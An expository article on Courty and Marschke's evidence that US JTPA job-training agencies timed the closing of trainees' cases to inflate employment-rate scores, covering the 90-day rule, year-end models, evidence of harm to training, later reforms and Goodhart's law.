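# Courty and Marschke's evidence of gaming in US job-training performance standards

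## The training program and the measure it rewarded

During the 1980s, the largest federal job-training program for poor people in the United States gave extra money to local agencies whose trainees had jobs on the day the agency closed their cases. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), the economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies timed the closings to raise their scores, and that this harmed the program's real goal. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), a book to which both economists contributed, reports that agencies' measured employment rate was 58.3 percent, but would have been 47.0 percent if they had reported everyone on the day training ended.

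The study bears on a general problem with proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of goals that are hard to measure. A school district, for example, might use test scores as a proxy for learning. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people have something to gain from raising it. The law does not specify how the proxy and the goal diverge or how much harm results. Both questions have at least partial answers for this program, because its scoring rules were explicit and a large experiment on the effects of training ran at some of the same agencies in the same years.

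The program took its name from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 and lasted until 2000. Martínez-Moyano and Marschke, in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems in JTPA*, put its budget at nearly $4 billion and the number of people it served at almost one million a year. A trainee might take a course to become a nursing assistant or a security guard, train on the job, catch up on basic schooling, or just get help looking for work. Training lasted about five months on average. According to Courty, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), in *U.S. Employment and Training Programs and Performance Standards System Design*, the main part of the program had money for less than 3 percent of eligible people, so local staff had a good deal of choice over whom to admit.

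More than 620 training agencies ran the program, each with a monopoly in its own area. Some were city, county or state offices and others were private, and most hired contractors to do the training. The federal government had little direct control over the agencies or their contractors. In *Making Government Accountable*, Courty and Marschke (2003) describe how the federal Department of Labor gave up a rigid, comprehensive set of rules for local offices and relied on a loose set of performance measures with money attached. It attached money because local bodies have aims of their own. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, give the example of a local government that trains each person too little so that it can serve more voters.

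### Why the Department could not measure what it wanted

In section 106 of the act, Congress told the Department to develop measures of the "return on investment in human capital", where human capital means a person's skills and knowledge. Skills can't be observed directly, but better skills should raise pay, so Courty and Marschke translate the aim into an earnings impact. This is what a trainee earns from the start of training onward, minus what the same person would have earned over that period without training. In Barnow and Smith's notation, the impact is Y1 − Y0, where Y1 is the outcome with training and Y0 is the outcome without it.

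An agency cannot observe Y0, what a participant would have earned without the program, because the participant went through it. The standard solution is to admit some applicants at random, keep the others out, and use the second group's earnings to estimate Y0 for the first. One such experiment, at just 16 of the agencies, took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million, so this method is impractical for scoring 620 agencies every year.

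Comparing each trainee's earnings before and after the program is unreliable, though it would be far cheaper. People tend to enroll after a setback, so their average earnings dip just before they enter (economists call this Ashenfelter's dip), and some would have recovered without the program.

Timing is also a problem, because training should raise earnings over a working life, but a manager needs to know this year whether this year's work was any good. Courty and Marschke contrast this with a company, whose owners can judge a chief executive by the share price because it moves as soon as a decision changes expected future profits. No such price exists for a trainee's future earnings.

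### The employment rate, the standard and the award

The Department settled for outcomes it could record quickly. For most of the program's first decade, the most important was the employment rate at termination, which is the official closing of a trainee's case. The rate is the share of people terminated in a program year who had a job on their termination date. It is a short-term version of Y1 with no Y0 subtracted.

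Barnow and Smith report that the Department wrongly believed that virtually all participants were unemployed when they entered. If that had been true, a participant who had a job at the end would almost always have found it after entering. But Courty and Marschke (2011) note in *The JTPA Incentive System* that a person who entered with a job and left with the same job counted as employed at termination, so an agency could score a success without changing the person's employment.

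The rate was also an average over closed cases only. An idle trainee, someone who had finished training but whose case was still open, did not affect the agency's rate. The count restarted every program year. Program year 1987, for instance, ran from July 1, 1987 to June 30, 1988.

An agency had to reach a performance standard to earn an award, which was an addition to its budget. Courty and Marschke give the example of an agency with a standard of 64 percent. If 65 percent of the people it terminated during the year had jobs on their termination dates, it would start the next year with an award.

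The Department did not hold every agency to the same number. For the employment rate it began from a national "departure point", set so that about three-quarters of agencies would have passed it in the preceding two years, and then adjusted for local conditions with a regression, a statistical estimate of how much each condition had moved agencies' results in the past. Courty and Marschke reproduce the 1987 worksheet for a hypothetical agency. Local unemployment there was 0.8 points above the national average, and the weight on unemployment was −0.623, which took half a point off the standard. The agency also got credit for enrolling more welfare recipients than average. In all, the worksheet lowers the standard from 62.4 to 56.6 percent. (The separate effects printed in it add up to a cut of only 3.8 points, so either the table omits something or the total is wrong.)

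The states decided what a passing result was worth, and Courty and Marschke, who collected the rules of 16 states for 1987 to 1989, found no two alike. They differed first over who qualified:

- Indiana required an agency to meet all of its standards before it could receive anything.
- Minnesota in 1987 required five out of seven.
- Iowa had no such hurdle and paid for each standard an agency exceeded.

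States also differed in how they rewarded results above the standard. Georgia, like many states, paid the full award to any agency that met the standard and nothing extra for exceeding it. Under such a rule, the agency in the example could gain a great deal by raising its result from 63 to 65 percent, but nothing more by raising it to 75 percent. In Illinois, the award kept growing until a result was 40 percent above the standard. New Jersey ranked its agencies against each other.

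The act reserved 6 percent of JTPA funds for awards and for technical help to agencies that failed to meet the performance standards. Among 385 agencies with data from the second half of the 1980s, the average award was about $120,000, or 7 percent of an agency's budget. The median award was 6 percent of the budget, and the largest was nearly 60 percent.

Little of this money seems to have reached the staff, so it isn't obvious why they cared about it. Agencies could spend up to 30 percent of an award on pay, but only three of 30 administrators in one survey said they gave bonuses out of it. In 1994, all 11 administrators whom Courty and Marschke reached by telephone denied ever doing so. The two economists suggest other motives. A bigger budget lets a manager hire more people and train more clients. Local politicians liked to cite awards as evidence of their success against poverty. Outsiders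 also had few other precise figures for judging an agency, so the scores mattered for reputations and careers. These motives are plausible, but the economists argue for them without measuring them.

The variation among states is a problem for the 2004 article, which Courty and Marschke themselves list among the studies that used only the federal guidelines. They call those guidelines an "incomplete and possibly misleading" description of the incentives that agencies faced. The problem is probably less serious for findings about the employment rate at termination than it would be for findings about a minor measure, because the employment rate counted most toward awards.

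### The 90-day rule

Any measure that records a person's status on a single day needs a rule for choosing the day. A school can use the end of the school year, but job training under JTPA had no common end date. People enrolled throughout the year, took courses of different lengths, and might go on to a second service if the first did not lead to work. Caseworkers learned what a trainee needed as the training went on, and the Department wanted them to be free to act on what they learned, including by deciding when the trainee was finished.

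The choice of measurement date greatly affected the score because these trainees moved in and out of jobs often. Courty and Marschke point out that someone who rarely worked could still count as a success if the date fell during a job, though the date had no effect on the long-term value of that person's skills.

JTPA's predecessor, the program under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA), let agencies close a case whenever they liked. Toward the end of CETA, the Department introduced JTPA-style measures to prepare for the new program, but did not tie money to them. It observed that agencies were keeping some participants enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with them. An agency did not have to report an unemployed trainee as a failure until it closed the case, and Courty and Marschke conclude that agencies were "apparently" hiding bad results this way.

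Some of those old files may have stayed open through neglect. No award depended on the scores under CETA, and according to a history of the program cited by Courty, Heinrich and colleagues, performance standards were still being developed when JTPA replaced CETA.

The Department wrote a 90-day rule into JTPA that required agencies to terminate the enrollment of anyone who had received no training services for 90 days. The Department described the rule as a way to give programs "some latitude in securing jobs for their customers" while stopping them from keeping unsuccessful participants indefinitely. Some latitude is reasonable because a person who finishes a course on a Friday may need a few weeks to find work, and a count taken that day would miss a job that the training had made possible.

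But the compromise let the agency choose when to close a case, from the last day of training to ninety days after, and the agency could check whether the trainee had a job before deciding. The Department had stopped agencies from holding cases open for years, but they could still wait up to ninety days for unemployed trainees to find work.

### The National JTPA Study

The evidence on how agencies used those 90 days comes from the National JTPA Study, a seven-year experiment. The Department commissioned it to find out whether the training raised earnings and employment, but the data also proved useful for studying the agencies. It involved approximately 20,000 people at 16 agencies, in places as different as Oakland, Jersey City, Cedar Rapids and Butte, Montana. Between 1987 and 1989, the study randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could enroll or to one that could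 not for eighteen months. Because assignment was random, the difference in the groups' later earnings estimates the average effect on earnings of being offered a place. The timing also helped, because the Department was still using the employment rate at termination, which it phased out in 1990.

Measuring what an agency gained from its choice of date requires three facts about each trainee: the day training ended, the day the agency closed the case, and whether the person had a job on each of those days. The official score contains only the job status on the closing day. Courty and Marschke compared the score an agency reported with the score it would have had at the end of training. According to Heckman and colleagues, the data for this comparison came from the National JTPA Study, which followed individuals over time.

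Barnow and Smith note that the 16 agencies were not a random sample of the 620. The experiment randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group, so the way agencies were selected does not undermine comparisons between the two groups within an agency. But the other 600 or so agencies may have closed their cases differently, and the experiment offers no way to check.

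## How agencies chose when to close a trainee's case

An agency that cared only about its employment rate at termination had a simple way to get the most out of the 90 days:

- If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, close the case that day.
- If a trainee found a job within the next 90 days, close the case on the first day of work.
- If a trainee found no job, close the case on day 90, when the rule left no choice.

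Waiting on an unemployed trainee costs the agency nothing, because the case would count as a failure today and can't count as anything worse later. Waiting on an employed trainee is risky, because that person already counts as a success and may lose the job. Heckman and colleagues report that about a quarter of the trainees who had a job when their cases closed were no longer in the same job three months later. (Some had presumably moved to another job, so the chance of turning a success into a failure was probably lower than that.)

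An agency that follows this strategy records a success for everyone who has a job at any time between the last day of training and day 90. For example, a trainee who finishes a course in early January and works for one week in March counts as employed, even if they are out of work again by April.

### How much waiting raised the score

Courty and Marschke found that agencies in the National JTPA Study, on average, closed the cases of employed trainees on the last day of training, closed the cases of trainees who found work later as soon as the job began, and closed the remaining cases at the end of the 90 days. Barnow and Smith describe a graph in Courty and Marschke's earlier work with one spike in closures at the end of training, for people with jobs, and another at day 90, for people who had no job when training ended. The deadline alone doesn't explain the second spike, because agencies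 could have closed those cases at any point in the preceding three months but often waited until the last day.

The reported employment rate was 58.3 percent, compared with 47.0 percent at the end of training, a difference of 11.3 percentage points, or about 20 percent of the reported rate. Of every 100 trainees, 53 had no job when training ended. At least 11 of those 53, or at least one in five, must have had a job by the time their case was closed, so waiting allowed agencies to report them as successes.

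Waiting also helped agencies on another measure the program used in those years, the cost per trainee employed at termination. An agency's budget was fixed, so each extra trainee with a job lowered the average cost.

The Department based its standards on agencies' past results. If those results already included the gains from waiting to close cases, an agency that closed every case on the last day of training would have been at a disadvantage, because it had to meet a higher standard without those gains.

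The 90-day deadline limited what agencies could gain by choosing when to close a case. Martínez-Moyano and Marschke point out in *Exploring Change in Organizational Rule Systems* that an agency with no deadline could report a rate of 100 percent.

Even so, the 11.3 points probably understate how much agencies managed their dates. Barnow and Smith note that the comparison takes the last day of training as given, although agencies had some control over it too. If a trainee finished a course without a job, for example, an agency could send them to a job club and hope they soon found work. The 90 days would then start only when the job club ended.

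Agencies could also choose when to open a case. Some helped people look for work without formally enrolling them. If a person found a job, the agency enrolled them, counted a placement and quickly closed the case. If not, the agency never enrolled them, and they didn't count toward its score. At 12 of the 16 agencies, researchers interviewed people who had been assigned to the experiment's training group but never enrolled, and 53 percent had received some service. That figure doesn't show why the agencies didn't enroll them, but the Department considered the practice enough of a problem to tighten the enrollment rules in 1992.

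### An innocent explanation

The two spikes and the 11.3 points don't prove that the agencies were chasing awards. A conscientious caseworker who has never heard of the performance standards might also keep an unemployed trainee's case open, help with applications, perhaps arrange a second course, and close the case when the trainee starts work. The Department allowed the 90 days partly for this purpose. The closing dates would look the same as those of an agency that cared only about its score.

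How agencies handle cases at the end of the program year can distinguish the two explanations. An agency that wants an award has a reason to handle cases differently in June, when the year ends, than in October, and to check whether its employment rate so far is 62 or 66 percent. A caseworker who is only giving people time to find work has no reason to do either.

### The choice on the last day of the program year

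An agency that waits to close unemployed trainees' cases will have a pool of these idle trainees at the end of June. At any other time of year, a trainee leaves this pool by finding work or reaching day 90. On June 30, the agency can also choose to close a case, so that the failure counts in the old program year, or hold it open, so that the case counts in the new one.

Under the 90-day rule, an agency can carry a case into the next program year only if the trainee finishes in the last three months of the current one. Someone who finished training on March 31 reaches day 90 on June 29, so the agency has to count that person in the program year ending June 30.

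In a chapter of the book by Heckman and colleagues, Courty and Marschke work out what an agency should do with this pool. Their model covers two program years, and the agency gets an award in each year that it meets a fixed standard. During the year it can't be sure of its final rate, which depends partly on luck and the local economy. On the last day it knows where it stands. Let:

- N be the number of people it has terminated so far this year,
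- Ne be the number of those who had jobs,
- n be the number of idle, unemployed trainees still on its books,
- S be the standard, written as a fraction.

If the agency closes n1 of the n open cases, all of them count as failures. The number of successes stays at Ne and the total rises to N + n1, so the final employment rate is Ne/(N + n1). To earn the award, the agency needs

Ne/(N + n1) ≥ S, which rearranges to n1 ≤ Ne/S − N.

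The right-hand side is the number of failures that the agency can absorb this year without losing its award. What it should do depends on how this number compares with the pool:

- If the agency can absorb the whole pool, meaning that Ne/(N + n) ≥ S, it closes all n cases and starts the new year clean.
- If it has met the standard but can't absorb everyone, it closes n1 = Ne/S − N cases, rounded down, and carries over the rest.
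- If it has already missed the standard, it closes all n cases. It can't win an award this year, so extra failures cost it nothing, and they would hurt it next year.

Courty and Marschke say that an agency in the last position "takes a bath", an accounting term for when a company concentrates its losses in a year that is already bad.

The first condition can also be written as a margin. Multiplying out Ne/(N + n) ≥ S and dividing by N gives

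Ne/N ≥ S + S·n/N.

So the agency can close everyone if its rate so far beats the standard by at least S·n/N. (The chapter's wording puts this margin at n/N, which leaves out the factor S.)

An invented agency, for example, has terminated 500 people, has 40 idle and unemployed trainees left, and faces a standard of 64 percent. It can terminate all 40 and still meet the standard if its rate so far exceeds 64 percent by at least 0.64 × 40/500, or about 5.1 percentage points, which requires a rate of about 69.1 percent or higher. The table shows three possible years for this agency.

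| Terminated with a job (of 500) | Rate before the last day | Cases closed | Cases carried over | Final rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360 | 72.0% | 40 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 330 | 66.0% | 15 | 25 | 64.1% |
| 310 | 62.0% | 40 | 0 | 57.4% |

In the middle row, 330/0.64 − 500 is 15.6, so the agency can record 15 more failures and stay above 64 percent. A sixteenth would lower its rate to 63.95 percent, and it would lose the award.

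The final rates poorly reflect how the three years differed. The second year was 4 points better than the third before the last day, but looked nearly 7 points better afterwards. The gap between the first and second years shrank from 6 points to less than 3.

The agency could have reason to close these cases even though some of the people would find work if it waited. A person carried over adds one to next year's total but adds to next year's successes only if they find work. Carrying them over therefore helps the agency reach next year's standard only if their chance of finding work, p, is greater than S. Here the person would need at least a 64 percent chance of finding work in the days that remained. The 11.3-point gain from waiting suggests a chance closer to one in five, even over the full 90 days.

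The model leaves out a good deal. Barnow and Smith point out that it fits states that paid nothing extra for exceeding the standard. In Illinois, where the award kept growing above the standard, an agency in the top row would have received a smaller award in exchange for its clean start. A manager who worried about the agency's reputation might also hesitate to lower its rate from 62 percent to 57 percent.

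Martínez-Moyano and Marschke built the same rule into a computer simulation of an agency that enrolled 250 people a month for five years. They report that the simulated monthly terminations resembled the pattern in the real data. Because they had built the rule in, the match shows only that the rule could produce such a pattern.

### Three tests

Courty and Marschke tested the model on the records of the 16 agencies, and Heckman and colleagues summarize three results.

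Agencies waited longer to close the cases of idle trainees who were unemployed than of those who had jobs. The model predicts this difference, but so does the explanation that doesn't involve gaming.

Agencies also terminated unemployed trainees sooner when the trainees had finished in the last three months of the program year rather than the first nine. This is harder to explain as an effort to give trainees time to find work, because someone who finishes a course in May needs as long to find a job as someone who finishes in October. It could still reflect routine administration, since offices often clear out old files before the end of a year, whether or not any money depends on it.

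The third test compared agencies by their distance from the employment standard. Among unemployed trainees who finished in the last three months, agencies closed cases sooner if they were far above or far below the standard than if they were near it. The award accounts for early closing at both ends. Routine file clearing doesn't explain the pattern, since an office that clears its files every June would do so whatever its score. Nor does a difference in competence, because if well-run agencies simply processed files faster, the agencies at the bottom should have been slow. A shortage of local jobs might have made waiting seem pointless to agencies at the bottom, but it wouldn't explain early closing at the top. Courty and Marschke call the pattern "difficult to reconcile with any simple story of maximizing human capital". They also cite evidence that the timing used up resources meant for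 training.

An agency can time its closings this way only if it knows its score before the year ends. Barnow and Smith cite research by Carolyn Heinrich on an agency in Cook County, Illinois, where caseworkers and managers were keenly aware throughout the year of how they stood against their performance standards. That agency had technical resources that most others lacked, so it may not have been typical.

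I expect that the differences between states made the third result harder to detect rather than created it, because some agencies in the data had a reason to keep their scores high even when they were well above the standard.

The evidence has a narrower base than the first two tests, since distance from the standard varies only by agency and year, and there were only 16 agencies over a few years. The book also gives the direction of the three results but not their size, so year-end timing may have involved few trainees.

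The third test also concerns only what agencies did in June. It shows that they watched their scores and used closing dates to manage them, which makes it more likely that they considered their scores during the rest of the year. But an agency could have had good reasons to keep cases open from July to May and still have timed the closing of the leftover cases to help its score, so the test can't divide the 11.3 points between the two motives.

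### Timing around changes in pay

The program also had a standard for the average wage of trainees who were employed at termination, which complicates the advice to close an employed trainee's case at once. Closing the case secures a success but also fixes the wage the agency reports. If a trainee is likely to move to a better-paid job within the 90 days, the agency might do better to wait, even though the trainee could end up with no job. If a raise is unlikely, the agency should close the case immediately.

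Courty and Marschke looked for gaming among trainees who had a job when training ended and started another with a new employer within 90 days. The agency could report either wage by choosing when to close the case. According to Heckman and colleagues, agencies were more likely to have closed a trainee's case during the first job if the second paid less, as one would expect if they were trying to report the higher wage.

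This evidence on wages is weaker than the evidence on the employment rate. It covers only people who changed employers within three months, and an agency would have needed some warning that a trainee's pay was about to change. A caseworker who kept a case open to help someone out of a badly paid first job would produce much the same pattern. Barnow and Smith also consider the wage standard harder to game than the employment standard.

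## Whether the timing harmed training

An agency can inflate its score without harming anyone. Suppose a woman finishes a course on May 1 without a job and finds one on May 20. The agency can close her case on either date. Her training, job and pay are the same either way, and only her recorded employment status differs. If all of the 11.3 points came from choices like this one, the reported employment rate would be misleading, but the training would be no worse.

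But the timing can also harm training. Caseworkers might spend hours tracking people who have finished, leaving less time for people still in training. An agency might also end a course early to close the case before June 30. In their 2004 article, Courty and Marschke ask whether the timing "diverts resources (e.g., agents' time) from productive activities" or is only an accounting phenomenon. They conclude that it harmed the program's goal.

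### A model of the ways to raise a score

In a chapter of the 2011 book by Heckman and colleagues, the two economists give a model that separates the harmless ways of raising a score from the harmful ones. An agency divides its effort among tasks, where a task might be one trainee or a group of trainees. For each task, let:

- e be the effort the agency puts in,
- m be the amount that each unit of effort adds to the score,
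- v be the amount that each unit of effort adds to the program's real goal (valued in the same units as m),
- c be a number that sets how quickly the cost of effort rises, so that the total cost is ½ce².

An agency that cares only about its score chooses the effort e that maximizes me − ½ce², which is e = m/c. The Department of Labor would prefer the effort that maximizes ve − ½ce², which is e = v/c. It can't order that amount because it sees the agency's total score but not the effort behind each task.

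Substituting the two efforts into ve − ½ce² shows that the agency's choice reduces the program's net value by (m − v)²/2c. In a hypothetical job-search workshop with m = 3, v = 1 and c = 1, the agency puts in three units of effort, for a net value of 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. One unit would have produced 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the loss is 2. The workshop does some good, but at the agency's level of effort the program would be better off without it.

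The economists use m, v and c to define three kinds of response. The examples below apply their definitions to JTPA.

| Response | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting manipulation | m > 0, v = 0, c = 0 | Leaving an unemployed trainee's file open until the trainee happens to find work |
| Gaming | m > 0, v ≤ 0, c ≥ 0, with v < 0 or c > 0 or both | Cutting a course short in June in order to close the case that program year |
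| Marginal misallocation | m ≠ v, v > 0, c > 0 | Admitting the applicants likeliest to have a job at the end, when training would help others more |

Under these definitions, an open file is an accounting manipulation only as long as nobody spends time on it. If a caseworker gives up afternoons to phone former trainees just to find out whether they have a job yet, c is above zero and the agency is gaming. (When c is exactly zero, the formula m/c has no finite answer, and the agency manipulates as much as it can. In JTPA, the number of idle trainees and the 90-day rule set the limit.)

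In their 2004 article, Courty and Marschke use "gaming" more loosely than in 2011, for any strategic reporting that raises an agency's award, whether or not it does harm. In their 2011 terms, they were asking whether the timing was accounting manipulation or gaming.

Marginal misallocation is harder to demonstrate than either, as the example in the table shows. Critics of JTPA called this practice cream skimming. Barnow and Smith cite a study of Tennessee by Anderson and colleagues, who estimated that 61.6 percent of participants would have been placed in jobs, instead of 70.7 percent, if eligible people had entered the program at random. But some of that gap may reflect who chose to apply. Even if staff caused all of it, they did no harm unless the people they turned away would have gained more from training. Heckman, Smith and Taber found that staff at the Corpus Christi agency favored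 applicants with poor job prospects.

Timing is easier to classify because a date on a form can't add to anyone's skills, so v is zero for the date itself. This is one reason economists have studied timing so much. It is still uncertain whether agencies used staff time or changed the training to get the dates they wanted.

### When an overseer can discount inflated scores

If timing takes nothing away from training and raises every agency's rate by 11.3 points, the Department can subtract 11.3 points from every score or raise every standard by that amount. The awards then go to the same agencies that would have won them without the timing.

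The Department can correct for inflated results only if it knows about them. Otherwise it will mistake the effect of timing for the effect of training, and may pay the most to the agencies that manipulate their dates the most.

Subtracting the average inflation from every agency's score also fails if agencies inflate their scores by different amounts. Suppose that at one agency 50 percent of trainees have jobs when training ends, and the agency reports 65 percent. At another, 55 percent have jobs and the agency reports 60 percent. The average inflation is 10 points. Subtracting it leaves the first agency with 55 percent and the second with 50 percent, so the agency with the worse result still ranks higher.

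Another problem with timing at the end of the program year is that agencies with different results can report the same score. In the earlier example with a standard of 64 percent, an agency with 330 successes out of 500 closed 15 more cases and finished at 64.1 percent. With 325 successes, it could have closed seven more and finished at the same score. The Department can't tell from the final score which of these happened.

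Even manipulation that takes no resources from training can do indirect harm, by sending awards to the wrong agencies and misleading the Department about which ones train people well. If the Department corrected perfectly for gaming, it would fix the awards, but trainees would still have lost staff time and weeks of training. Courty and Marschke therefore recommend eliminating gaming outright. For marginal misallocation, they recommend adding more detailed measures or having someone judge the agency's work directly.

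### The evidence of a cost

Courty and Marschke looked for a cost in trainees' earnings impacts and in the length of their training. In the 2011 book, Heckman and colleagues report three findings:

- Earnings impacts were smaller at agencies that did more to time their closings.
- Agencies were more likely to cut training short suddenly in June.
- People who received training in June had smaller earnings impacts than other trainees.

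Courty and Marschke interpret the last finding as a sign that staff put less time and effort into training as the program year ended.

An agency can't close a case while the person is still taking a course, so it has a reason to shorten training in June. An agency just short of its standard might hurry a trainee with a job offer out of a course so that the success counts this year. One that has already missed the standard might end training for people with poor prospects so that their failures don't count next year.

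Barnow and Smith write that all the analyses indicate an "apparent (and surprisingly large)" harm, but they don't quantify it. The 2011 book gives only the directions of the effects.

Such a large harm to training is surprising because changing a closing date takes little work. Courty and Marschke wrote in 2011 that pure accounting manipulations probably do less direct damage than the other two kinds of response. Managing the dates may have taken much more staff time than expected, but the size of the effect may also mean that the comparisons picked up something other than timing.

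### Whether timing caused the smaller impacts

The National JTPA Study randomly assigned which applicants could enter training, but not how much each agency timed its closings or which trainees attended in June. The random assignment therefore doesn't settle whether the timing harmed training. Members of the control group had no training month or closing date, so they can't serve directly as a comparison group for June trainees.

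Barnow and Smith describe the comparisons as non-experimental. Courty and Marschke explained in their 2003 paper that such comparisons are weak because two groups can look alike in the data but differ in motivation and in other ways that bias the estimates.

The comparison between agencies has the weakest support because it depends on how much each agency timed its closings, and the experiment covered only 16 agencies. If each agency counts as one observation, a correlation must be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual test. One or two unusual agencies could produce or hide a correlation of that size.

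Badly run agencies might also have both adjusted their reporting dates more and trained people worse. Local conditions could produce a similar pattern, since trainees in a town with few jobs would take longer to find work and might gain less from new skills.

Courty and Marschke's measure of timing makes this problem worse. According to Barnow and Smith, they used the average wait between the end of training and the closing of the case, but bad training can itself lengthen that wait. Suppose two agencies both close employed trainees' cases at once and keep the others open for 80 days on average. If 60 percent of trainees at the first agency have jobs when training ends, its average wait is 32 days. If only 40 percent do at the second, its average wait is 48 days. The second agency appears to engage in 50 percent more strategic timing, although both follow the same policy. Comparing waits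 only among trainees who were unemployed when training ended would reduce this problem.

The June findings avoid some of these objections, because an agency with bad managers in June probably had the same managers in October. But June differs from October in other ways. Community colleges taught some of the courses, and their terms often end around June. Contracts with training providers may have expired at the end of the program year. The people still in training at the start of summer may also have differed from those who trained in the fall.

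The definition of a June trainee also matters. The 2011 book refers to people who received training in June, while Barnow and Smith refer to people whose cases closed in June. The second definition would be a problem because agencies had reason to close many unemployed trainees' cases that month. Those trainees would tend to have low earnings afterwards even if their training had been as good as anyone else's.

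Courty and Marschke had a partial answer to the objections about the calendar. Barnow and Smith report that the pair also examined whether the year-end impacts depended on how close an agency was to its standards. As with the closing dates, a June decline that varied with the agency's score would suggest that the awards caused it, not the calendar. Barnow and Smith count this analysis among those that indicate harm, but they don't describe the pattern.

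Of the three findings, the shortened training is the most direct evidence of harm, because it concerns the service trainees received and doesn't depend on an estimate of what they would have earned without training. The earnings findings also suggest harm but are more open to other explanations. Together, the three findings make it likely that some of the timing was gaming in the 2011 sense, but they don't show how much of the difference in earnings impacts the gaming caused.

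In 2011, Courty and Marschke wrote that the research on such responses "rarely compellingly addresses the fundamental efficiency question" of how much the responses reduce welfare, and they did not exempt their own work. Barnow and Smith are more definite and treat gaming as one of the drawbacks of a performance system. Their article is the main outside assessment, although Smith later edited the 2011 book with Courty and Marschke.

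### Timing in companies and the navy

Other researchers had already found people timing their results around a deadline. Heckman and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Healy of managers whose bonuses depended on annual income targets. The managers used their discretion over when to report income to smooth their pay from year to year.

A 1998 study by Oyer, which the book also describes, compared otherwise similar companies whose fiscal years ended in different months. Their sales varied more at the end of the fiscal year, when the companies calculated salespeople's bonuses, than in the middle. This comparison can separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the season, which is impossible with the JTPA data because every agency's year ended on June 30. But the comparison doesn't show whether salespeople changed only the dates on their reports or also how hard they worked.

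Navy recruiters seem to have changed how hard they worked. In *Do Incentives Matter?* (1990), Asch studied recruiters who could win prizes for enlisting people. They generally enlisted more people as the date they became eligible for a prize approached, and markedly fewer right after winning one. Recruiters with high past output, who were more likely to win anyway, eased off as the date approached. In *Navy Recruiter Productivity and the Freeman Plan* (1990), a report on recruiters in Chicago, Asch concluded that their behavior fit the incentives but might not fit the navy's goals.

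None of these three researchers measured how much the timing harmed the organization, as Courty and Marschke tried to do. In a later study, *Workplace goals and output quality* (2014), Arkes and Cunha looked for such harm in data on every navy recruit from fiscal years 1998 to 2010, when recruiting stations had monthly goals for the number of people they enlisted. They found that the quality of recruits fell significantly toward the end of the month. The data covered 156 month-ends across every season, so a school calendar or a summer slump could not easily explain the decline.

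## What happened when the measure changed, and what this shows about Goodhart's law

In 1990, the Department of Labor phased out the employment rate at termination and began to score agencies on follow-up measures, which covered the three months after an agency closed a case. These measures were based on whether the person had a job at the end of that period, how many weeks they had worked during it, and how much they had earned.

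The change made timing less useful because a single day no longer decided the score. A one-week job could count as a full success under the old measure, but it added only one week out of thirteen to the new count of weeks worked. An agency also had to choose the closing date three months before learning whether the person would still have a job.

Agencies still had some reason to hold a case open until a trainee found work, because someone with a job today is more likely than an unemployed person to have a job in three months. Courty and Marschke argue that the switch should have made such timing less attractive, but they didn't measure how much of it remained.

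The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had investigated JTPA and seemed to find that the termination measures led agencies to favor quick job placement over services that built lasting skills. The Department changed the measures at least partly in response, so timing may not have been its main concern.

### What agencies did during the follow-up period

For a survey in January and February 1994, Courty and Marschke approached the 16 agencies that had taken part in the National JTPA Study, and 13 agreed to participate. They sent managers written questions and took their answers by telephone two weeks later. Of the 11 administrators who answered the part about follow-up, nine said caseworkers had begun monitoring people from termination until the follow-up date. The other two said they did not influence whether a client kept a job.

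One agency called each person in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 to check whether they were "ready for follow-up survey", and offered counseling and placement help to anyone out of work. Another called in week 10 and urged unemployed people to find a job by week 13. Some agencies offered childcare, transportation or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep a client until the third month. All the administrators said they stopped contacting people after that.

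Some of this help was probably good for trainees. Childcare can get a parent through the first months of a job, and the JTPA rules allowed support after termination so that caseworkers would stay in touch. But a trainee's needs don't change between week 13 and week 14, so the measure is the most likely reason that all these agencies stopped helping at the same point. Courty and Marschke suggest that the reform may just have moved the agencies' attention from the day of termination to a day three months later.

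The survey is weak evidence of how much agencies changed. Most administrators answered from memory, and the question was directly about whether they could influence an employer's decision to keep a client. The survey also can't show whether the money spent on the aid would have done more good as training.

Agencies could prepare for the follow-up date because they knew when it was. Courty and Marschke propose checking employment on a random date within a fixed window, much as tax authorities choose at random whom to audit. With a long enough window, an agency would have to spread its help across the whole period, but the Department would wait longer for results.

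### The removal of the cost measure

In 1990, the Department also phased out the measure of cost per trainee employed at termination, because officials had come to believe it discouraged longer training.

Barnow (2011), in *Lessons from the WIA Performance Measures*, describes a 1988 evaluation whose researchers interviewed staff at 30 local programs and 87 service providers in eight states and analyzed the program's annual reports. In states that put more weight on costs, agencies tended to serve fewer people with serious barriers to work. Agencies that worried about the cost standard also tended to design less intensive services. Costs were hard to compare because some agencies paid for part of their training with money from other programs. In August 1992, Congress repealed the legal requirement for cost standards and barred governors from using them to make awards.

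Marschke later estimated the effects of both reforms and found mixed results. According to the 2011 book by Heckman and colleagues, the follow-up measures seemed to encourage the kinds of intensive training that raise long-term earnings. But once the cost measure was gone, agencies offered more vocational classroom training, the longest and most expensive of the main kinds of training and the one with the smallest earnings impacts. This lowered average impacts, offsetting the gain from the follow-up measures.

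The cost measure had at least one good effect that its critics missed. Agencies trying to save money had avoided the least effective training, though not because it was less effective.

There are two reasons for caution about this finding. Barnow notes that Marschke used differences in the incentives facing the agencies in the National JTPA Study, so other differences between those agencies may explain part of the result. The experiment also followed people for only about 30 months. A long course takes up some of that time, and its benefits may arrive after the follow-up ends.

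### The cycle of gaming and revision

Courty and Marschke see these reforms as part of a repeated cycle. The Department introduces a measure, local managers learn how to raise it without training people better, and the Department finds out and revises the measure. The managers have an advantage because they work with the rules every day, while the officials who write them are far from the agencies.

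Courty and Marschke conclude that the Department can't choose a good measure just by checking beforehand which one tracks the goal most closely. An experiment might show that agencies with high employment rates also produce the largest earnings impacts. If the Department then rewarded the employment rate, and gaming was the easiest way to raise it, the agencies with the smallest impacts could score highest. In their view, the only way to learn how easily agencies can game a measure is to start using it.

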